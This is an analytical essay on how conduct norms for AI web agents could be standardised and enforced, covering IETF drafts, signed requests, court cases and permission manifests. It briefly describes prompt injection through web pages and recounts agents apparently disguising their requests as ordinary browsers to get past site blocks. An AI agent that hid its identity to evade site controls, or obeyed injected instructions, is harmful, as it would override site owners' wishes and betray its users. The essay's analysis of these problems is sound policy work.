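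According to the IETF minutes, Altanai Bisht objected to ruling out behavioural security altogether. Co-chair Orie Steele drafted the minutes with Claude Code, and the speakers' names in them are provisional. Bisht did not expect a protocol to solve deepfakes, but thought it should carry audit signals to help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. This was a modest request, and the charter's framework already included "confirmation and evidence requirements" for agents' actions.

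Suresh Krishnan, a backer of agentproto and co-chair of AIPREF, expected the IETF's OAuth group to deal with what an agent may do and how to communicate that policy. OAuth is a standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. It suits permissions well, but an agent can behave badly while staying within its permissions. For example, an agent allowed to book restaurants for its user could reserve tables at six of them for Friday and cancel five an hour before dinner, making those five lose business even though every booking was permitted.

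Mark Nottingham asked in the session's chat why building these functions into a protocol was better than managing them at the endpoints, the programs at either end of a connection. He was asking about sessions and context, which Richard Barnes also thought looked like a problem for applications. The case for using a protocol is even harder to make for behaviour. The network that carries the six bookings has no way to detect that five are spare, but the agent does, so its vendor is in the best position to prevent them. However, each restaurant is also an endpoint and sees only its own booking. To notice the pattern, the restaurants would need a common way to identify the agent.

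Naveed Ihsanullah raised the related problem of who owns an agent. Under the draft charter, agents would have identities separate from their users', so that people could revoke an agent's access and tell its actions from the user's. But sessions end and credentials expire. Ihsanullah argued that an audit is worth building only if someone can identify who was responsible for the agent, and asked whether the group would list durable ownership as a missing piece. The minutes record no answer. Thomas Hardjono had earlier asked whether the framework would include ways to assign legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested. In the case of the spare bookings, a restaurant might find an expired credential in its records and have no way to tell whether to complain to the user, the vendor or a company that had hired the agent out.

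### Six requirements compared

This work is usually described as being about interoperability. The table lists six requirements to test that description, taken from agentproto, DAWN, MCP and AUDIT. AUDIT, another IETF proposal, would standardise records of what agents do.

| Requirement | Where it appears | What happens if a program ignores it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume a session after a network failure | agentproto | The exchange breaks off and the task may fail | Interoperability rule |
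| Publish an agent's address and protocol | DAWN | Clients can't reach the agent | Interoperability rule |
| Limit an agent to some of its user's permissions | agentproto | A service that checks refuses the request | Interoperability rule, if services check |
| Revoke an agent's access separately from its user's | agentproto | A service that doesn't check still lets the agent in, at the user's risk | Conduct norm for the service |
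| Get confirmation before an operation | agentproto, MCP | The operation succeeds, perhaps against the user's wishes | Conduct norm |
| Record who started an action and on what authority | AUDIT | The action succeeds, but nobody can trace it | Conduct norm |

Only half of these are interoperability rules if they are classified by who suffers from a breach. But the planned IETF standards would mostly specify what a program can check. An agentproto standard could define the format of a confirmation request. An agent that sent a malformed request would then get no answer, but one that never sent a request would break nothing. The usual description is therefore roughly right about what the documents would require, but it leaves out the reasons for several of the requirements.

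The three conduct norms in the table mainly protect users and the organisations that deploy agents. None protects the owner of an unfamiliar server in the way that Retry-After and robots.txt were meant to. The closest thing in the agentproto slides is a requirement to detect endless loops, since two agents stuck in a loop could keep calling someone else's tool. The open problems in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao and Liu, 2026) are discovery, delegated authorisation, transport and the transfer of context, and do not include protecting third parties.

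### Why engineers avoid conduct

A rule of conduct needs terms that different programmers will interpret the same way. Participants in the Vienna session hadn't agreed on what "AI agent" meant, and several asked for a definition. A ban on excessive bookings would also have to specify how many are excessive. Six dinner reservations for one evening probably are, but asking six suppliers for quotes is a normal part of a purchasing agent's job. TCP's designers had an easier task because they could use a lost packet as the sign of congestion.

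Conduct is also hard to test. Two teams can connect their programs and check whether each handles the other's cancellation message correctly. No comparable test shows that an agent will cancel a room booking when it should, because that depends on the model, its instructions and the situation. When Imperial and colleagues tested models, changing only the wording of the request made a large difference. A vendor could also replace the model after its agent passed a conduct test, and the result might no longer apply.

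Protocol engineers also doubt that they should settle some of these questions. AUDIT's draft charter, in Kuehlewind's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), limits the group to technical building blocks and excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks. *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting* lists authentication, authorisation and gaps in current standards among the subjects of a March 2026 meeting, which about 100 people attended. The IETF has groups and methods for those subjects. AIPREF's difficulties are a good reason for caution about policy questions, and a narrow charter gives a group a better chance of finishing.

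That caution doesn't justify excluding conduct permanently. The IETF has written conduct norms before, including congestion control and the filtering of forged addresses. In both cases, engineers found a narrow behaviour they could describe precisely. Norms for agents might begin with loops, repeated requests and failure to stop after a cancellation, and not cover whether the agent's plan was good.

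### Records that later rules could use

Supporters of the current work can reply that conduct norms will need common formats for delegation, revocation and audit, and that somebody has to write these first. Kühlewind (2026) makes a large part of this argument in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. When an assistant asks a travel agent program to arrange a trip, and that program tells a hotel's system to book a room, each company may log its own step, but the logs have no common way to connect the user's request with the permission each program held and the resulting booking. Kühlewind proposes a shared format for the records and a way to pass identifying information along with each request, so that an investigator could find out who started the action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed along the way.

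In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe a design that also allows optional evidence that a record is genuine. They revised the draft in September, but it remains an individual Internet-Draft. The IETF scheduled a BoF on the proposal for its November 2026 meeting, with privacy and the difference between logging and auditing on the agenda. Privacy is a serious concern because a record detailed enough to explain a booking may also reveal where someone was going and why.

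In Becker's terms, such records would raise the chance of getting caught. Revocation would also be a sanction, because a service could shut out a badly behaved agent without locking out its user. The five restaurants in the booking example could compare records and block the agent. To seek compensation, they would still need the durable owner that Ihsanullah asked about.

The chain of records would be easy to break. In a reply to the proposal, Sweeney (2026) pointed out that some services rely on cookies, long-lived keys or their own session tokens instead of OAuth. An agent working through a browser where its user is already logged in may look just like the user, as Google Web Accelerator did to 37signals. Web Bot Auth, which IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced as a working group in October 2025, would help identify automated clients by letting them sign their requests.

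A good format also doesn't give anyone a reason to follow the rule it expresses. Retry-After, for instance, has a clear format, but some AI fetchers still retry too soon. Supporters are right that later norms will need these formats, but someone will still have to write the norms and give vendors a reason to follow them.

### Company protocols and open standards

Companies have been much faster. If DAWN meets its proposed date, its protocol specification will arrive about three years after Anthropic released MCP. The delay also makes it hard for the IETF to know what to standardise. When agentproto's backers were proposing a session layer in July, Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next edition of MCP would remove its own sessions. Jonathan Rosenberg argued that MCP's trouble with sessions showed the need for a new protocol. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which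 already handled sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on an IETF one. Trammell suggested a smaller job for the IETF: defining the meaning of the identifiers that A2A and similar protocols use to link related tasks.

The IETF and the Linux Foundation's projects differ less in openness than they first appear to. The Linux Foundation's projects publish their specifications and take suggestions from outsiders, though each project's maintainers decide what to accept. An IETF group has to answer objections before it can go ahead. But open procedures don't guarantee a broad range of participants. The people who presented the case for agentproto worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Alibaba and Cisco, while restaurants and small websites had little visible part in the discussion. The groups also share participants. Someone from MCP proposed a change to the agentproto charter,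 and the original request in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* relied on shared participants to keep the IETF and the open-source projects in touch.

The IETF and vendors offer different kinds of accountability. The IETF leaves a public record of who objected to what, which vendors do not, but it has no control over any agent. A vendor can add a confirmation step to its own product within weeks, and customers know whom to blame if it fails. The vendor can also drop a safeguard just as quickly, as OpenAI did when it removed its statement that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt.

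Letting companies go first on message formats probably does little harm, because a bad format causes trouble for the companies that use it. A bad conduct norm, however, often harms people outside the company. The IETF's duty to answer objections would help those people most, if they took part and vendors then adopted the result.

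## Who could enforce a norm of conduct on an AI agent?

A vendor has little reason to follow a burdensome norm unless someone can detect a breach and penalize the vendor for it. The site an agent visits is well placed to do both because it receives the agent's requests and can refuse to answer them. But the site first has to know whose agent it is dealing with, and the User-Agent header gives only a name that anyone can copy.

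### Signing a request

The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is standardising a way for automated clients to prove who runs them. The method builds on RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing HTTP messages. It uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The vendor signs with a secret key and publishes the other key so that anyone can check the signature. A signed visit works like this:

1. The vendor publishes its public key at a standard address on its own domain.
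2. Before the agent requests a page, its software puts together a short text containing selected parts of the request, such as the name of the site, along with the current time and an expiry time. It signs this text with the secret key.
3. The software sends the request with extra headers that contain the signature, list what it covers and give the domain where the site can find the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature against the request it received.
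5. If someone has altered a signed part, or the signature has expired, the check fails and the site can treat the request as anonymous.

Suppose ChatGPT's agent signs a request to a restaurant's site. The restaurant can't use that signature to pose as ChatGPT to a hotel, because the signature covers the restaurant's address. The signature also expires, which limits how long anyone could reuse it at the restaurant.

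A valid signature therefore proves that someone with a particular domain's secret key authorised a recent request to this site. The group's charter, which IESG approved in October 2025, leaves out most of the other things a site might want to know:

| What the site wants to know | Does a valid signature tell it? |
|---|---|
| Which company or developer runs this agent? | Yes, by domain name, unless someone has stolen the key |
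| Who is the agent's user? | No. The charter excludes authenticating users |
| What will the vendor do with the page? | No. The charter excludes a vocabulary for bots' intents |
| Has this agent behaved well elsewhere? | No. The charter excludes tracking or assigning reputation |
| Is an unsigned visitor a person or a bot? | No. The charter excludes detecting bots that don't take part |

Leaving out intent was probably wise, given that AIPREF has spent nearly two years on a vocabulary for the use of content. The last exclusion matters more for enforcement, because signatures make operators easier to catch only if they choose to sign, and an operator who plans to ignore a site's rules will leave its requests unsigned.

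But a signature, unlike the evil bit, can benefit the operator that sends it. The charter mentions protection against impersonators, and it also mentions sites that want to offer automated visitors a different level of service.

The group planned to send its main specifications to the IESG in April 2026 and a Best Current Practice on running the system in August. In October 2026, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) still listed signed requests among "proposals". But companies have not waited for a finished standard. ChatGPT's agent mode, for example, signs its requests.

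### Recognising agents that do not sign

A site can also try to identify agents from how they connect and behave. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with five small tasks, such as answering a quiz question or waiting for a delayed message, and sent six kinds of agent to it. Three were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three were open-source. People and ordinary crawlers did the same tasks for comparison. The researchers recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of each connection and what the visitor did on the page, and trained a simple classifier on the results.

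With all of this information, the classifier identified every type of visitor correctly. After only three requests, it scored just over 60% on F1, a measure that combines how many of a group's visits the classifier finds with how often its identifications are right. Unlike a signature, which works on the first request, the classifier needs several to work well. This is a serious limitation for simple page-fetching, since the fetchers OpenAI and Anthropic offer to programmers typically send one request per question.

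The perfect score comes from a controlled experiment on a single site, where every visitor had the same instructions. Kang and colleagues note that a page's content affects how agents behave on it. Agents also change with each software update, and an operator trying to avoid detection could try to imitate a person's browser.

Even a very good classifier would turn away many people if sites used it to block agents. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, 10,000 of them from agents, and the classifier is right 99% of the time for both agents and people. It would block 9,900 visits from agents and 9,900 of the 990,000 visits from people, so half of the blocked visits would be from people.

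Recognising the software also doesn't identify who is responsible for it. If a site's operator learns that a visitor is using Browser Use, one of the open-source programs in the study, the operator still can't tell which of its many users to complain about. Fingerprinting is more useful for finding unsigned agents and slowing them down than for holding anyone to account.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

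A single small site can't do much harm to an AI company by refusing its requests, but Cloudflare can, because it can refuse them for so many sites at once. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites unless the owner allowed them. The default matters because few owners set up blocking themselves. Kang and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites had done so.

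These defaults have begun to cover agents as well as crawlers. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that a large network they don't name now blocks programs it classifies as agents from pages with ads on new domains. The rule closely resembles the one Cloudflare introduced for training crawlers in September 2026.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading its customers' blocks. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine listed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers included details from the pages. Cloudflare also reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, they received requests disguised as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser, sent from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated that there were three to six million of these disguised requests a day. Cloudflare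 removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and started blocking the disguised requests.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers running in data centres. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued that opening a page to answer someone's question isn't crawling, and that Cloudflare was treating a user's assistant like a malicious bot.

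If Perplexity's figure is right, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic by a factor of more than 60. That would be an embarrassing error for a company whose business includes identifying bots, and would show why sites want signatures. But the smaller figure doesn't show that Perplexity respected the blocks. The argument about users explains why Perplexity might ignore robots.txt, but not why a fetch on Perplexity's behalf should look like Chrome.

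Cloudflare didn't need anyone else to accept its evidence before acting. It wrote the classification, judged the breach and imposed the penalty, and it sells bot-blocking services to the site owners who benefited. Acting this quickly makes a gatekeeper effective, but it would also make a mistake damaging to a small AI company with less money and publicity than Perplexity.

### What honest agents and newcomers get

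A site that can identify an agent can refuse it as well as admit it. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that openly stated what they were and who ran them. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 18.9%. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The researchers examined four large merchants in more detail, and three refused both programs at the pages that listed their offers.

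These figures don't show how many of the sites would have admitted the same programs if they had hidden what they were. But a vendor whose agent identifies itself and can't read a large share of travel sites has an obvious reason to run it through a customer's ordinary browser instead. If sites use signatures mainly to refuse agents, signing will put vendors at a disadvantage and they will avoid it.

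Blanket blocking also harms people who are not scraping. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* warns that blanket blocking and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, undermine accessibility tools and useful automation. A blind person who asks an agent to fill in a form may have no other practical way to complete it.

New companies face a different problem, because sites have reason to distrust names they don't know. A domain name costs only a few dollars, so anyone can publish a key, and a badly behaved operator can abandon one name and start again with another. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when names are easy to replace, communities tend to protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers. A site that does the same will accept signatures only from names it already knows, and most site owners will let a company such as Cloudflare choose those names.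 Email already works partly this way, as people who run small independent mail servers have found.

Signatures could also reduce privacy for some people. Someone using ChatGPT can remain anonymous to the site, because the signature identifies OpenAI. A person who runs a downloaded model has no vendor to sign for them, so if they sign with their own key, the sites they visit can recognise it and share data to link that person's visits.

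The charter addresses some of this. The group's document on operating the system must cover the effects on "the openness of the web", and the group should consider the burden on clients and sites while avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". The group can design for this, for instance by letting sites check signatures without a central registry, but it can't stop a site from accepting only five companies' signatures, or a gatekeeper from making that the default.

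### Robots.txt in court

Courts can impose much larger penalties than a blocked request, but they need a legal basis, and American site owners have tried several.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, was an early candidate for enforcing such norms. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the company hiQ scraped data from public LinkedIn profiles even though LinkedIn had prohibited it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the CFAA probably didn't apply. As Chang and He explain, the court suggested that victims of scraping could try contract, copyright or trespass claims instead. LinkedIn's contract claim succeeded in November 2022, when a district court found that hiQ had breached the user agreement.

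A user agreement is an ordinary contract, and Chang and He argue that robots.txt can form one too. On their account, the site's owner offers access on certain terms by posting the file, and a crawler's operator accepts those terms by sending a robot to read the file and take the pages. In return, the owner gets a site that is easier to find. Chang and He rely partly on *Register.com v. Verio*, in which a US appeals court held in 2004 that a person who takes a benefit while knowing its conditions can be bound by them without clicking "I agree".

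This argument works better against search engines than against AI companies, because a training crawler brings the site few readers and it is harder to say what the owner receives. Acceptance also depends on knowing the terms, so a company whose crawler reads robots.txt and disobeys it is easier to sue than one whose crawler never opens the file. Chang and He accept that only litigation could settle the matter. In 2024, a federal judge added another obstacle by dismissing X's claims against the data company Bright Data, partly on the grounds that copyright law overrides state-law claims that would give a site similar control over the copying of public posts.

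Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, fits complaints about overloaded servers better. In 2000 a California court treated robot visits as trespass to eBay's computers and ordered Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site, to stop sending robots to eBay about 100,000 times a day. Three years later the California Supreme Court narrowed such claims in *Intel v. Hamidi* by requiring actual or threatened damage to the computer or its functioning. An AI fetcher that sends six requests instead of one is unlikely to meet that test on its own, even if thousands of such fetchers together would.

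Chang and He therefore propose using negligence law, under which crawler operators would owe site owners a duty of reasonable care and could be liable for less tangible harms when they ignored robots.txt. That would suit conduct norms well, because a court could consider what a careful operator would have done. But courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and a publisher's loss of readers would usually count as one.

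In copyright, robots.txt has mattered mostly as evidence of permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued Google for showing stored copies of his pages. The court found that he had given an implied licence, since he knew how to tell Google not to keep copies and hadn't done so. Chang and He infer that an owner who wants to deny such a licence needs to post an exclusion. A Disallow line can remove the implied permission but not fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

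Site owners have also argued that robots.txt is a digital lock, which US copyright law forbids people to break. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected this argument in the publisher Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to the lawn. The ruling fits RFC 9309's statement that its rules are not access authorisation.

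### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A crawler visits sites for its operator, but a shopping agent visits them for a customer who may have an account there. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered who is responsible for such a visit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that it didn't allow this. The main dispute was over Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant in the User-Agent header. Identifying it would have let Amazon block it.

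Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. On 4 August the appeals court cancelled that order. It held that Amazon would probably fail to show that *Perplexity* had "accessed" its computers, for three reasons:

- The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool.
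- Access means entering a computer system. The user's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions. The user therefore gains access, with the Assistant's help.
- The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

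The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this the right conclusion legally and technically. Amazon said it disagreed, remained confident in its case and was considering its next steps, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

The Ninth Circuit ruled narrowly. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or whether greater control over the Assistant would change the answer. It also noted that Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service with customers. Amazon could therefore suspend a customer for using Comet, but that would punish someone who wanted to buy from it.

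The reasoning depends heavily on where the browser runs. When ChatGPT's agent mode opens a page, an OpenAI computer contacts the site, so a vendor in that position would find it harder to argue that only the user had gained access. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. The court assumed without discussion that Power Ventures had gained access. A vendor worried about the CFAA could reduce its risk by moving the browser to the customer's computer, which would also make the agent harder for sites to identify.

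### The EU's code of practice

A machine-readable refusal has more force in European law than in US law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyse it automatically, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. A publisher's robots.txt can therefore affect whether copying is legal in the EU, whereas a US court might consider it only as evidence of an implied licence.

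The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, builds on this rule. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it. They also agree to identify and follow other suitable machine-readable reservations, such as metadata in files, if they are widely used. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

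Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright reservations. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a large vendor, such a fine would be far more serious than losing access to one site.

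The commitment applies to crawlers that collect material for training. It does not clearly cover a fetcher that opens a page to answer a user's question. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how robots.txt applies to such fetchers. To check what a company had trained on, a regulator would also need access to the company's records.

### Granting partial permission

Blocking, suing and fining all start from a refusal. Site owners may instead want to allow some actions and refuse others, such as letting an agent look up an order but not cancel it. In October 2026 Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, and Meta announced an open standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) names Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the other companies involved. Three days later,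 Sierra published a draft and announced 35 more partners.

The Personal Agent Protocol site presents the current choice as all or nothing. A company either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the customer, with all the customer's powers. In one of its examples, a hotel lets any agent search for rooms, but shows reservations only after the user signs in and takes bookings only with the user's approval. The agent gets access in stages:

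1. It reads a file called poppy.json on the company's site, which lists the services and permissions on offer.
2. It can start a session as a guest, for instance to check whether something is in stock.
3. If the task involves an account, the user normally signs in on the company's own page through OAuth and chooses what the agent may do.
4. The agent receives access limited to those permissions, which the company can check on each request.
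5. The user or the company can withdraw the access later.

PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reproduces an example from the protocol with separate "orders:read" and "orders:write" permissions. The example says that "orders:write" covers exchanges, returns and changes to bookings, and warns that its effects may be irreversible. If a user grants only "orders:read" and the agent tries to return a jacket, the shop's server can refuse. The limit on the agent's powers then works as an interoperability rule, and the shop doesn't have to trust the model's judgement.

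The agent's vendor benefits too, because a direct connection is faster and more reliable than clicking through a website. This gives the protocol an advantage over robots.txt, since crawler operators who comply with robots.txt mostly give something up.

Large platforms have also made adoption easy. According to PyTorchKR, version 1.0 appeared in mid-November with more than 100 partners. Every Shopify shop was to publish the file automatically, and Meta's personal agent, Muse, was to look for it on each site it visited. But Lane (2026) notes in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* that the protocol had gone through four drafts in a month. The software in use hadn't caught up. When PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four files still used version 0.4, so an agent that understood only version 1.0 couldn't have used them.

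The protocol can't control an agent that doesn't use it. A user can still give an agent a password and let it work through the ordinary website, and some companies may allow agents to sign in that way under the protocol itself. Signed approvals were still only planned in November, so the protocol had no standard way to give the hotel cryptographic proof that its guest had agreed to a particular booking. Permissions also do little to limit volume or purpose, so they wouldn't stop an agent from making spare restaurant bookings.

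Under the Personal Agent Protocol, each company decides which agents to allow, so a hotel could let a student's home-made agent search for rooms or admit only agents from companies it already knows. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, a consultant's commentary, Neely (2026) expects most customers to accept whatever permissions a company recommends, which would give great influence to whoever sets the defaults. Neely also asks who governs the standard and whether an uncertified agent can still reach a business. Competition may limit any one group's control for now, since Stripe and Shopify have also joined a rival protocol run by Visa.

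## Where does the process break down for capable autonomous systems?

The Personal Agent Protocol works where a company has named an action in advance and its server can refuse it. Most norms of conduct are not enforced this way. Those that held did so partly because programs were predictable and their owners were known. In 1994 a robot's author could read Koster's text, add a few lines of code and expect the robot to behave that way until someone changed it. Other robot authors knew who ran it, and the usual harm from a breach was some wasted bandwidth.

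An AI agent that can plan, spend money and write programs undermines those conditions, though much simpler programs had already undermined some of them. The table lists six assumptions behind informal standards and distinguishes the problems that predate such agents from those that are new.

| Assumption | How simple programs broke it | What capability adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the rule and fixes it in code | Programmers misread the rule or never opened it | A model decides again at every step | Fails for the model, holds for the fetcher |
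| Breaches trace back to a lasting identity | Anonymous scrapers and forged addresses | Short-lived agents that pass work to one another | Weakens |
| A breach is small and reversible | Google Web Accelerator deleted customers' pages | Agents can pay, publish and write their own programs | Fails for agents with such powers |
| A rule can cover a single request | A download tool opened nine well-behaved TCP connections | Plans that spread over many companies | Fails |
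| Agents together behave no worse than one | Congestion collapse | Each agent leaves a problem to the others | Weakens |
| People write the standards, and fast enough | Robots.txt took 28 years to become an RFC | Models change within months, and AI drafts some of the text | Weakens |

### Rules that a model reads for itself

If a programmer misreads a rule, the program makes the same mistake every time, so a site's owner can find the fault in the logs and the programmer can fix it. A model reads the rule during a task, if it reads it at all, and decides each time whether it applies. In ScrapeBench, the decision often depended on how the researchers had worded the instructions. An engineer who investigates a lapse may not be able to reproduce it.

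On the other hand, a model can understand rules that no parser could. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* builds on this ability with a proposed file called agent-permissions.json, which a site publishes at a standard address, much like robots.txt. Its *resource rules* cover parts of a page, such as a button or a form. Its *action guidelines* describe behaviour in ordinary language, using Bradner's capitalised verbs. A restaurant's file might contain the following, along with a short block of metadata:

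```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#booking", "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": {
      "human_in_the_loop": true,
      "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 2, "window_seconds": 3600 } } }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Hold a table that your user does not plan to use." }
]
```

The resource rule lets an agent submit the booking form at most twice an hour, and only after a person confirms. The software that drives the agent's browser can check this before each submission, regardless of the model's output. The guideline deals with spare bookings, which no program can recognise by looking at a form, so the agent's software gives the guideline to the model along with the user's task. The proposal's examples include making bots add "_bot" to the user names they register and discouraging bulk bookings.

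*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* concedes that nothing guarantees compliance with the guidelines, but suggests that many agents would comply if they had the chance. The paper presents a Python library that reads manifests and a tool that writes them, which shows that the format is practical, but it doesn't measure how often models follow the guidelines. The ScrapeBench results are somewhat encouraging, since Claude and Gemini left most prohibited sites alone once they had the full text of the rules.

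The proposal suits shops, booking services and government portals, which want agents to succeed. It is less suited to sites that depend on advertising, because even a well-behaved agent doesn't look at advertisements. For developers, having an agent read the file is an easy way to reduce the risk of being blocked. If the popular toolkits read the file by default, developers would have to do extra work to ignore it, and similar inertia helped TCP's congestion control.

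The file also lets strangers address the model. Attackers already hide instructions in web pages to hijack agents that read them (prompt injection), so the proposal recommends treating the manifest as untrusted text. This is sound advice, but the vendor still has to decide which of the file's instructions the model should follow. A hotel could write that agents MUST NOT look at other hotels before they finish a booking. Under one workable policy, the model would follow instructions that narrow what it does on the site and ignore any that add a task or restrict it elsewhere. It would then follow the restaurant's guideline and disregard the hotel's.

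### What vendors train their models to do

A vendor can also train a norm into a model, so that every copy starts with it. A few vendors supply most of the agents people use, so one company's decision can reach millions of agents. Jacobson's congestion control spread similarly through Berkeley Unix.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and that the new edition groups its guidance under five values, including minimising harm. The new edition also adds a default about following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution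 for Claude. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) calls it the stated alignment objective for the models tested. The constitution's January 2026 edition also relies more on explained values than on detailed rules.

Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution gives website owners authority over the model. The Model Spec has a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. Anthropic's constitution has the same three levels and tells Claude to treat instructions found in documents or search results as information. This makes sense because an agent that obeyed every web page would be easy to hijack. An earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the risks of agents.

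But a site's rules reach the model through the same channel as a hijacker's instructions. The model can therefore treat the restaurant's guideline only as evidence of what the owner wants, which it has to weigh against the user's request. The result depends on how the vendor trained the model to treat other people's wishes.

A general principle leaves much of this open. The "relevant social norms" arguably include robots.txt, but OpenAI says in its documentation that the file may not apply when a user asks for a page. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI also cautions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

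A vendor's specification has one clear advantage over an RFC, because the company that writes the rule also trains the model and can test the result. But the vendor doesn't have to answer outsiders' objections before publishing. Some of the harm from a bad rule falls on restaurants and publishers, who have no equivalent of the IETF's last call in which to object.

OpenAI put its Model Spec in the public domain, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and Anthropic did the same with Claude's constitution, so other vendors are free to copy either text. If several vendors trained their models to treat strangers' sites in the same way, the IETF could later document that practice, as it did with HTTP. People who run downloaded models could still retrain them to drop the norm.

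The first assumption fails outright for the model, because nobody fixes its choices in advance. Vendors can reduce the problem by enforcing as many rules as possible in ordinary software, including rate limits, bans on pressing certain buttons and requests for confirmation. The model then has to apply only the rules that need judgement.

### Agents that don't last

Anonymous scrapers and forged source addresses defeated the second assumption long before AI agents existed. Signed requests help by tying an agent to a domain, but agents create a new difficulty because they may exist only as long as their tasks. The robot authors on Koster's mailing list had reputations that lasted for years, whereas an agent that runs for ten minutes has no reputation of its own to protect. Its name may last longer, but the vendor may change the model behind it, so a restaurant that had no trouble with an agent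 in June knows little about how an agent with the same name will behave in December.

Agents also pass work to one another, and the agentproto session in Vienna showed how unsettled this is. According to the IETF minutes, Pamela Dingle pointed out that revoking an agent's access is especially hard if the agent is no longer available. Stephen Farrell worried that the authorisation information agents would have to pass on was very complicated, and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely. The draft charter wanted services to authenticate agents separately from their users, and Thomas Hardjono asked whether this would cover an autonomous agent on its own hardware, such as a medical robot. Cullen Jennings, who supported the work, thought some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today.

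The best reply is that the vendor is still there even if the agent is gone. A restaurant needn't know which copy of a model made an extra booking if it can complain to the company that ran it. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to find than many of the people who ran web robots in 1994, and they have more to lose. This reply works well for agents that vendors host, but not for a downloaded model on a rented server. In that case, the site's owner is in the same position as with an anonymous scraper.

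Chains of agents are the harder case. If a user's assistant calls a travel agent's program, which calls a third company's booking tool, each company answers only for its own part. Records like those Kühlewind proposes would help if every company in the chain kept them. The assumption has weakened, but it still holds for much of the traffic that site owners complain about.

### Breaches nobody can undo

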